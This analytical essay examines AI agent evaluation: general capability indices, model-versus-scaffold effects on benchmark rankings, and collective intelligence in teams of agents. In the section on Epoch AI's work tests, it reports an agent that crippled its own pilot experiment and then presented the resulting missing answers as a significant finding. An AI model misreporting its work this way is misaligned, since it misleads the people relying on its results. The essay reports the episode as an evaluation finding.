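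Long tasks can also make success rise abruptly when a general score hardly changes. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether both models could attack a simulated corporate network with strong defenses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026).

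A single general ability that grows smoothly could produce a sudden jump in what an agent can finish. Suppose a task has 30 steps and one failure ruins it. If the chance of success at each step rises from 90% to 99.5%, the chance of finishing rises from 4% to 86%. This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents can often retry a failed step.

### Near ties on the index

Epoch AI has also compared its index with how well models do its staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch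 AI could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two models' scores on the index were also close, at 166 and 169. In November, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The successors were again nearly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

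A gap of 17 points is large for anyone choosing between the two, but not especially surprising. In Zhu's analysis, a general score explained 77% of the variance in real work. If the same were true here, and scores on that work had a standard deviation of 20 points, two models with identical general scores would differ by at least 17 points about one time in five. With only a few tasks and one attempt at each, luck would add to the differences.

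The failures suggest that the index might miss some of what open-ended tasks require. Models generally did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in the October round, it set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. According to Hong and colleagues, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to communicate its point.

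Both models had the tools they needed for these tasks but were weak at judging what mattered. Most benchmarks don't require this judgment, because they state the goal precisely and grade the answer automatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. If this is right, the model's score on the index could rise without its work for Epoch AI improving much.

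Other tests of practical work don't all rank the models in the same order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but reports that it was poor at software engineering. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, Anthropic reported 41% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those last two models had tied at 169 on Epoch AI's index the month before, so their tie carried over to freelance work, while the models in another tie on Epoch's index differed by 17 points in research work. A single agentic score wouldn't explain these results well either, because GPT-6.2 Astra can rank first or well behind depending on the kind of work.

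## How much comes from the model and how much from the scaffold?

The scores in the last section came from agents, but rankings usually credit them to models. To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, researchers need results for the same model in several scaffolds and for several models in the same scaffold.

Three studies from 2026 examine the effects of the model and the scaffold, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the explained differences in success. In another, changing the scaffold can reorder the models almost completely on some benchmarks. In the third, adding a number for the model to a number for the scaffold predicts quite accurately how an untested pairing will perform.

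### Additive effects and interactions

A scaffold's effect is additive if it helps every model equally. It is an interaction if the benefit depends on the pairing. "Equally" has to refer to some scale, because a model that already succeeds 95% of the time cannot gain 20 points. Item response theory provides a suitable one. Suppose that scaffold B is one unit better than scaffold A:

| | With scaffold A | With scaffold B |
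|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 88% | 95% |
| Weak model | 50% | 73% |

Scaffold B adds 23 points to the weak model's score and only 7 to the strong model's, but its effect is additive because it moves both models one unit along the horizontal axis of the S-shaped curve. If it had helped the weak model and hurt the strong one, no additive formula could describe the results.

### Predicting new pairings

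Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model and each scaffold an ability of its own:

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)

They fitted this formula to public results on programming benchmarks. The same agent rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does, so the formula can put results from several leaderboards on one scale.

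To test it, they hid all the results of some agents and predicted which tasks those agents would complete. Each hidden agent's model and scaffold had to appear separately in other agents. They couldn't use two of their four benchmarks for this, because every model there ran in the same scaffold. They measured accuracy as the probability that an actual success was given a higher predicted chance of success than an actual failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

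| What the prediction uses | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often other agents complete the task | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| One ability for the whole agent, estimated with its own results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The last row is a ceiling for methods of this type. The additive formula covers 80% of the distance from the first row to the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. For 30 hidden agents, the predicted ability was about as accurate as an estimate from running each one on ten randomly chosen tasks.

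This result is useful for predicting how a new combination will perform, but it is weaker evidence that abilities really add. Ge and colleagues also tried other formulas on hidden results from SWE-bench Verified. The sum of the two abilities scored 0.939. Using only the larger ability, which assumes that a good scaffold can make up for a poor model, scored 0.937. Using only the smaller, which assumes that a poor scaffold ruins a good model, also scored 0.937. A measure that barely distinguishes these opposite assumptions would probably also miss a moderate interaction.

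The ceiling is based on a single ability for each agent across all tasks, so it does not account for any scaffold effects that help with some tasks but not others. A prediction can come close to this ceiling even if such effects are large.

The data are also sparse, since 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis occur only once. If a scaffold has run with only one model, nobody can tell whether it is good in general or just suits that model, and the formula counts both as scaffold ability. As a check, Ge and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with estimates from a single common scaffold. The two correlated at 0.974, but the average model in that comparison had run in only about three scaffolds, including the common one, which they acknowledge may explain the high correlation.

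The estimated abilities of models run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those of scaffolds run from −3.0 to 1.5. The lowest scaffold is a simple method that retrieves relevant text for the model, and without it the range starts at −1.1. So the model matters more across the whole sample. But the fifteen best models span only 2 units, less than the 2.6 units spanned by the scaffolds without the lowest one. Someone choosing among leading models might therefore gain as much from changing the scaffold as from changing the model, although the extreme scaffold values are the least certain.

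### Two scaffolds with the same tools

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with more than 25,000 runs. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in each of two scaffolds, on tasks from eight scientific domains. The tasks included identifying ions in a solution, planning the synthesis of a molecule and operating an atomic force microscope.

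In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its requests for tools as one stream of text. In the second, structured tool calling, the model makes each request in a fixed format that the provider's software reads directly.

Ríos-García and colleagues first asked the models separate questions about each domain to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in that domain. They then used a second statistical model to predict success on the tasks from these abilities, the domain, the breadth of the problem, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the problem for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. In all eight versions of this statistical model that they tried, the scaffold, the tool descriptions and a distinction between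 whole tasks and subtasks together accounted for less than 4%.

None of the eight versions had a term for the pairing of model and scaffold, so each assumed that changing the scaffold affects all three models equally. The published scores contradict this assumption. These are the averages over the 17 sets of tasks:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
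| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks a distant third with one scaffold and a clear second with the other. In a task about placing molecules on a surface, it always succeeded with structured tool calling but never with ReAct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always succeeded with both. The model explains 77% of the variance among these six averages, the scaffold explains 5%, and the interaction between them explains 18%.

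The cause seems to be malformed output, such as a request with a missing closing tag, which GPT-OSS-120B produced in 41% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.5%. The scaffolds did not repair such errors or ask the model to try again. A few extra lines of code might have removed much of the interaction, so it is poor evidence that the model reasons differently in different scaffolds. It does show that the scaffold can have a large effect on one model even when its average effect is small.

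The 1.5% also measures only the effect of the format in which a model writes its requests, because Ríos-García and colleagues treat tools as part of the environment and gave every agent the same ones for a given task. It doesn't measure what an agent gains from a browser or a code runner, which is the main concern under tool breadth. The researchers deliberately left out more elaborate scaffolds that plan ahead, summarize earlier work or divide a job among several agents.

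The 41.4% reflects reasoning ability specific to each domain rather than one general ability, so a model could be strong in one domain and weak in another. Higher reasoning ability went with more success in every domain and at every breadth of problem, as we would expect if reasoning is a shared resource. But with only three models, anything else that makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than the other two would produce much the same pattern.

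In a further experiment, the researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. When agents had to build a program that predicts the properties of materials, one or two good steps raised success above the baseline. When they had to identify ions or work out a molecule's structure, early steps didn't help, and success rose only when the replay covered almost the whole solution. A scaffold that supplies a good start evidently cannot replace the reasoning that these tasks require later.

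Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures they found, but their data don't establish this. One of those failures was ignoring evidence, which occurred in 68% of the runs they checked for it. They checked only ReAct runs, because those contain explicit reasoning, so the figure can't show that the failure is independent of the scaffold. A scaffold that made the model account for each piece of evidence might make the failure less common.

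### Signal for one question, noise for another

Neither study measures how much the scaffold changes which tasks an agent completes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, do, using generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for cases where a score depends on several conditions at once. A student's mark on an essay, for example, depends on the student, the topic, the examiner and combinations of these, such as an examiner who likes one student's style. For agents, the corresponding formula is

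log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

The log-odds are the input to the S-shaped curve. A "×" marks an interaction, so "task × scaffold" is a scaffold's extra advantage or disadvantage on a particular task. Below, V is the variance of a term across the data, with M for model, S for scaffold and T for task. V_rest is the variance from chance and from anything that depends on model, scaffold and task together.

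The reliability of a ranking is the variance that the ranking is supposed to reflect, divided by that variance plus the variance that could disturb the order. For a ranking of models, this is

V_M / (V_M + V_TM/tasks + V_MS/scaffolds + V_rest/(tasks × scaffolds))

The scaffold's own effect raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it doesn't change the differences between models. Those differences still include the interaction between model and scaffold, and averaging it out requires testing the models with more scaffolds.

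Suppose that V_M and V_MS are both 1 and that every model runs in two scaffolds. With unlimited tasks, the terms divided by the number of tasks disappear and the reliability is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67. No number of tasks can raise it further. If V_TM is also 1 and V_rest is 3.3, its usual value in this kind of analysis, the formula gives:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
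| 50 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.78 |

Doubling the number of scaffolds helps far more than multiplying the number of tasks by ten.

The calculation changes for someone who wants to rank complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. The scaffold's effect and its fit with the model then belong to what the ranking should reflect:

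(V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_TM + V_TS + V_rest)/tasks)

If V_S is 0.5 and V_TS is 1, fifty tasks give a reliability of 0.96. So the same results can rank agents almost perfectly but rank the models inside them only moderately well.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to 22 benchmarks. Most of their findings come from the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which include 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. (They count one model at two reasoning settings as two models.) They used the other 13 benchmarks to check one result. On the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models.

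They also introduce inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. The highest value was 0.852, on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The lowest was 0.151, on Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out errands on live websites. These values are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

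Adding unlimited tasks to Online-Mind2Web would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, and none of the nine benchmarks would gain as much as 0.10. The reported reliabilities match what the formula gives for a single scaffold. On the same estimates, averaging each model's scores over two scaffolds would raise the reliability on Online-Mind2Web to about 0.26, which is still poor.

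The value can be low even if scaffolds don't make a large difference. If the models being compared are nearly equal in ability, V_M is small, and even a modest interaction can change their order. Some benchmarks also provide little information about interactions. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models appear in only 14 pairings, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

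### Which terms point to integration?

The terms of this decomposition correspond fairly well to the two hypotheses. If an agent's success comes from integrated competence in its base model, strong models should stay strong across tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, so V_M should be large. If success comes from tool breadth, each scaffold should do well on the tasks its tools suit and badly on others, so V_TS should be large.

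Hardy and colleagues estimated all the terms together across the nine benchmarks. Leaving out chance, and comparing agents on the same task so that its difficulty cancels out, their figures imply roughly these shares of the variance between agents:

| Term | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 14% | The model is better or worse everywhere |
| Model × benchmark | 6% | The model is good at one kind of work |
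| Model × task | 18% | The model is good at particular tasks |
| Scaffold | 15% | The scaffold is better or worse everywhere |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 11% | The scaffold suits one kind of work |
| Scaffold × task | 25% | The scaffold suits particular tasks |
| Model × scaffold, on all benchmarks or on one | 10% | The two fit well or badly together |

The largest term is the variation in how scaffolds perform from task to task, as tool breadth predicts. Two scaffolds might each complete 50 of 100 tasks but have only 30 of them in common. For the 40 tasks that only one of them completes, a user's choice of scaffold would determine whether the task gets done. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds vary more than models from task to task. They also note that a developer would ideally choose a different model and scaffold for each task, but that this is impractical.

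Only effects that persist across benchmarks can make scores on different benchmarks correlate: the model's own effect, the scaffold's own effect and the part of the fit between them that is the same on every benchmark. In the same table, the first two are about equal, so a general factor calculated from agents' scores would reflect the scaffolds about as much as the models. Even a modest general effect of the scaffold can be enough to make scores correlate. In the earlier example of agents with six independent tools, that effect made up only a third of the variance, and the interaction between scaffold and task made up the rest.

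These shares are rough, particularly for scaffolds. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so there is very little evidence on whether a scaffold that does well on one benchmark would do well on another. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scaffold's general effect runs from 0.06 to 1.74, compared with 0.52 to 1.07 for the model's.

The estimated size of the interaction between model and task also depends on the method. It accounted for 1 to 11% of all variation in separate analyses of each benchmark, but 40 to 57% in a method based on distances between results. The distance-based method has no separate category for chance, which probably inflates its estimates. But the main analysis may still underestimate how many narrow skills the models have.

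Even precise estimates would not by themselves show why a scaffold or model does well. A scaffold can suit a task because it has the right tool, allows more steps, or keeps more of a long document in view. A large V_TS is therefore evidence that scaffolds are specialized, but the specialization may not come from separate tools. Similarly, a model can be better everywhere because of one shared capacity or because its developer improved many separate skills together, as in Epoch AI's contingent world. A large V_M would be evidence that the model matters wherever it is used, but not of which explanation is right.

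The fit between model and scaffold is perhaps the most direct clue. If competence is integrated, a capable model should cope well with unfamiliar tools, so its rank should not depend much on the scaffold. This seems to be true on CORE-Bench Hard but may not be on Online-Mind2Web. However, a scaffold that can't read certain websites, or a model that formats its requests incorrectly, could make the rankings there agree less across scaffolds without any difference in how well the models reason.

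### Does the model effect carry over?

Hardy and colleagues tested whether the persistent model effect predicts results elsewhere. They ranked models by this effect and compared the ranking with four outside benchmarks. Two of these overlapped with benchmarks in their own data, so they removed the overlapping benchmarks before comparing. As an alternative, they ranked models by a simple average of each model's scores.

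They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

| Outside benchmark | Models | Persistent model effect | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
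| Average | | 0.79 | 0.46 |

On τ²-bench, a tau of 0.87 means that the persistent effect put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the right order, compared with 10 for the simple average. A model's simple average is higher if the model was run with a good scaffold or on easier benchmarks, and the statistical model is meant to remove both advantages.

The samples are small, and the interval for the improvement includes zero on each of the four benchmarks. The improvement is in the same direction on all four, which is encouraging. The agreement itself is good evidence that models differ in something that carries over to new tasks and scaffolds. If an agent's success depended only on its scaffold, removing the scaffold's contribution should have left nothing to predict results elsewhere.

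But the persistent effect is ambiguous in the same way as the general factor of language models, and nobody adjusted it for release date or model size. Hardy and colleagues say the result is not proof of "a universal one-dimensional agent capability".

Their nine benchmarks are also much less correlated with one another than the benchmarks behind most studies of language models. Of the 36 pairwise correlations between models' scores, 32 are positive, but the average tau is only 0.22. That corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of about a third, compared with Epoch AI's median of 0.73. The benchmarks therefore nearly form a positive manifold, but a weak one. Part of the weakness must come from having few tasks and comparing models of similar ability, and part from averaging each model's scores over whichever scaffolds it happened to run in.

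### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dozens, all for programming | Accuracy of predictions for single tasks |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three, very unequal in ability | Two simple ones with identical tools | Share of the explained variance in success |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54, many of them close in ability | 13, general-purpose and specialist | Whether a ranking would survive a change of scaffold |

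Much of the conflict comes from the choice of scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues chose two that differ mainly in format. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard typically compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, so the two can differ in their tools, instructions and way of working. Scaffolds will therefore account for more of the variance in the Leaderboard's comparisons.

The range of models matters just as much. In the pooled estimates of Hardy and colleagues, the variance of the model effect is about 0.6 and that of the interaction between model and scaffold is about 0.4. If each model ran in one scaffold on unlimited tasks, and we ignore models' strengths on particular benchmarks, the reliability of the ranking would be 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.6. The abilities of the models that Ge and colleagues studied seem to have a standard deviation of about 2, and so a variance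 of about 4. With that variance and the same interaction, the reliability would be 4/(4 + 0.4), or 0.91. An interaction of this size can easily change the order of two models released in the same month, but it hardly matters when comparing GPT-3.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The studies also addressed different questions. Differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks account for about 59% of the total variation on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Knowing a task's difficulty helps predict whether an agent will succeed at it, which is why Ge and colleagues reached 0.85 before they used any information about the agent. A ranking compares models on the same tasks, so difficulty cancels out and the interactions become more visible. The same results can therefore produce good predictions of single successes and an unstable ranking of models.

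Neither set of leaderboard results comes from a controlled experiment, because developers often choose which scaffold to submit with which model and may spend more effort adjusting the scaffold for a model they consider promising. Hardy and colleagues state that they make no claim about the effect of replacing one scaffold with another. Only Ríos-García and colleagues ran every model in every scaffold, but their scaffolds were the least varied.

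These results suggest that this year's agents outperform those from a few years ago mainly because their models are better. Among leading models at any one time, the scaffold may matter as much as the model, especially for which tasks an agent can complete. Hardy and colleagues found that agents' scores were less reliable than their rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of the scores was close to zero on several. This is a problem for safety thresholds that depend on a score.

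Ge and colleagues warn that the independence of model and scaffold "may cease to hold" as developers train more models together with specialized scaffolds. A model trained with one scaffold might lose some of its advantage in another, and adding separate model and scaffold abilities would then overestimate its performance there. In one contrary example from their data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several scaffolds from other developers than in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

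## Do teams of agents have a general factor?

Teams of language-model agents that do well on one task tend to do well on others. So far, this pattern is no stronger than we would expect from the models in the teams. Whether working as a team helps depends heavily on the task.

In a team, several agents exchange messages or pool their answers. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. The idea that a team could have its own general ability comes from research on groups of people, where psychologists still dispute it.

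### Groups of people

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 192 groups of two to five people tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single factor, called *c*, explained about 43% of the variance. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher on *c* when their members spoke about equally often and were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

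Later studies by members of the same team support this. One of them, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, found a similar factor in groups that communicated only by text, as agents do. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes a meta-analysis in which Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 of their own studies, with 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and *c* explained 44% of the variance.

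The factor in groups is considerably weaker than the one in individuals, although that percentage makes them look equally strong. The group tasks correlate at 0.27 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of individuals. With only five tasks, an average of 0.27 is enough for the first component to explain 42% of the variance.

Even some proponents of *c* now think it has parts. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analyzed 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with collective memory, attention and reasoning fit best. The model fit established groups especially well.

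Critics point out that few outsiders have replicated the result. *g versus c*, an earlier review led by Rowe, covered 19 samples, seven of them independent of Woolley and her co-authors. The original team and its collaborators reproduced *c* every time they tried, but all independent attempts failed at least partly.

In their own experiment, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups. Two factors, one for vocabulary and one for puzzles, brainstorming and memory, fit the scores better than a single factor. How equally members spoke, how well they judged emotions and the proportion of women did not significantly predict a group's total score, although Woolley and colleagues had linked all three to *c*.

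This is weaker evidence against *c* than it seems. The average correlation between tests was 0.26, almost the same as in the meta-analysis. Both statistical models fit poorly, and if one factor were enough, adding a second factor would improve the fit this much by chance about 7% of the time. With 29 groups, the correlation of 0.27 between judging emotions and total score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6. The two sides seem to agree on a weak positive manifold but disagree about how many factors describe it.

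They also disagree about how much a group's ability depends on its members. Rowe and colleagues cite work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. If that is right, *c* mostly reflects the intelligence of individual members, and the same could be true of teams of agents.

### Groups of language models

In *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 108 groups, each with fewer than ten agents, from eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several versions of Qwen. Agents answered a question, read the answers of the agents they were connected to, and revised their own. In some groups every agent was connected to every other, in others all messages went through a central agent, and in the rest the connections were random.

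The five tasks involved exam questions, competition mathematics, legal chess moves, short programs, and sentences that had to include a long list of concepts. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, although chess and sentence writing correlated at only 0.09. The first factor explained 66.3% of the variance and the second 18.7%.

A group's score on the factor depended on how strong its members were and on "skill congruence", which is roughly whether the stronger models had the more influential positions. For example, five groups contained the same five models and seem to have differed only in which one was at the center. Their scores ranged from 87 to 108 on a scale that resembles IQ, and the highest-scoring group apparently had the largest model at the center.

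The factor therefore reflects more than the average strength of the members. But it could still reflect only the central model's strength, if the other members mostly adopt its answer. To rule this out, we would have to compare each group with its central model working alone.

A factor would appear even if the agents ignored one another. Suppose that a group's score on each task is the average of its members' scores, and that groups choose their members at random. If single models' scores have variance v and correlate at r between two tasks, then for groups of n members

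variance of a group's score = v/n

covariance between two tasks = r × v/n

Dividing the second by the first gives the correlation, which is again r. Groups would therefore show the factor at full strength even without any teamwork. Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across single models, so 66.3% across groups is not evidence of an additional group ability.

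The 108 groups were also built from only eight models. If a group's performance mainly reflects its members' strengths, a chance pattern among those eight models will recur in many groups. With eight independent models and an observed correlation of 0.55, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.9.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the factor predicts performance on new tasks. They hid one task at a time, calculated the factor from the other four, and trained a statistical model to estimate the factor from a group's design. This estimate correlated at more than 0.6 with results on the exam questions, mathematics and programming, and less strongly with results on chess and writing. It predicted results on each hidden task better than the group's average score on the other four tasks did. They then added the estimate to two existing methods for designing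 teams automatically, which raised scores on new tasks by 1 to 12%.

These results make the factor useful for designing a team, but they don't show where it comes from, because a group's design includes its models, and a strong model is likely to do well on a new task with or without teammates.

### More attempts or better teamwork?

A team can beat every one of its members simply because it had more attempts. If a single agent solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent agents solves it is

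pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 40% chance of solving a question, at least one of four agents will solve it 87% of the time. This rate is called pass@4. Choosing the best of several answers is called best-of-n, and it only reaches this rate if somebody can recognize the right answer. The benefit also depends on how the chance of success varies across questions. If an agent always solves the same 40% of questions and never solves the others, pass@4 is still 40%.

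In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of this potential teams achieve. They tested 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. In a disjunctive task, such as a mathematics problem, the team needs one correct answer and a way to recognize it. In a compensatory task, such as estimating a quantity, members' errors can cancel out when the team averages their estimates.

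On five disjunctive benchmarks, pass@30, the share of problems solved in at least one of 30 attempts, was 5 to 20 points higher than the accuracy of a single agent. On school arithmetic, a single agent scored 34% and pass@30 was 54%. But increasing the team from two agents to 30 raised the accuracy of the most popular answer by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

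When agents read one another's answers and revised their own, their accuracy on school arithmetic rose by about 27 points, whether they had one teammate or 29. Much of this gain probably didn't come from teamwork. The agents were instructed to answer before explaining, so revising may have been their first chance to reason, and there was no comparison with agents that revised alone.

Averaging did little for estimates either, because copies of one model make the same mistakes:

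squared error = shared bias² + variance/n

The shared bias accounted for 87% of the squared error, so even an infinite team of copies could remove only the other 13%. A team of five different models made better estimates than its best member because the members' biases partly canceled. On disjunctive tasks, however, the best mixed team averaged 83%, while its strongest member scored 87% alone.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, propose a test of whether interaction helps a team. They count the tokens, or pieces of text, that the team produces and calculate how many independent agents could run on the same number. The team then has to beat a single agent, a majority vote of the independent agents, and finally their pass@n, which is the share of problems that at least one of them solves. No method of choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, so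 a team that does must have produced correct answers through its exchanges. Pass@n is a strict standard because a real system often can't tell which of its answers is right.

These are some of the results for teams of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B:

| Task | How the agents work together | Team accuracy | Pass@n for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science, same question for all | Two rounds of debate | 90% | 95% |
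| Decision with facts split among agents | Two rounds of debate | 69% | 70% |
| Decision with facts split among agents | Each passes on its own facts | 96% | 65% |
| Search of more documents than one agent can read | Agents organize themselves | 20% | 17% |
| Search of more documents than one agent can read | Three readers and one agent to combine their findings | 93% | 17% |

When every agent had the same information, none of three existing team methods beat a majority vote on any of six benchmarks. Teams did much better when the information was split among the agents and they passed it on. In the decision task, the facts every agent had pointed to the wrong option, so an agent working alone usually chose it. Debating spread these mistaken conclusions, but agents corrected them by forwarding the facts without comment.

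But the comparison agents also had only part of the facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, so the team's 96% mainly shows that agents can make up for the experimenters' splitting of the facts by communicating. The document search is better evidence that teams help, because no agent could read everything and the work had to be divided.

### Measuring synergy directly

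Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks whether agents form an integrated group at all, regardless of how well they do. The method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents, the information that their current behavior gives about their future behavior has four parts:

total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

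Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. The two switches for a staircase light are an example of pure synergy. We can't tell from the position of one switch whether the light is on, but we can if we know the positions of both.

Riedl tested this with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

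Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents received plain instructions, a persona with details such as an occupation and personality, or a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. To check that apparent synergy was not a coincidence, Riedl compared the results with data shuffled to break the links between agents.

Average synergy was above the corrected baseline in all three conditions. The behavior of three agents together significantly predicted the group's next error only with the third set of instructions, which suggests that these groups were better coordinated. However, on one main test, only 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, below the 5% expected without synergy. The evidence for synergy comes from combining many groups and correcting for bias. The estimates also rely on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is hard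 to estimate from short games.

The three conditions also had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, perhaps because they needed different roles and a common goal. Riedl does not claim that a group beats a single agent, and in this game it probably wouldn't, because a single agent that chose the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. Synergy therefore indicates whether a group is integrated, not whether it is capable, and one guessing game can't show whether the integration is general.

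### The same tools, with more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on work with tools, using nine models and six benchmarks. Every version had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In a centralized team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the other two kinds, agents debate, and one of the two also has a coordinator.

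| Work | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

On average, teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent, but results ranged from 80.8% higher to 70.0% lower. Financial analysis is easy to divide, so one agent could read the news while another read company filings. In the game, an agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the object. Teams split these steps among agents, which added messages without saving any work.

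The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage. With about 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent took seven turns on average and the most elaborate kind of team took 44, so each of the team's turns was about a sixth as long. Teams with far more computing power might lose less. The best team size also depends on the measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning suffers beyond three or four agents, while *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight. However, a team that uses few tokens can still do poor work.

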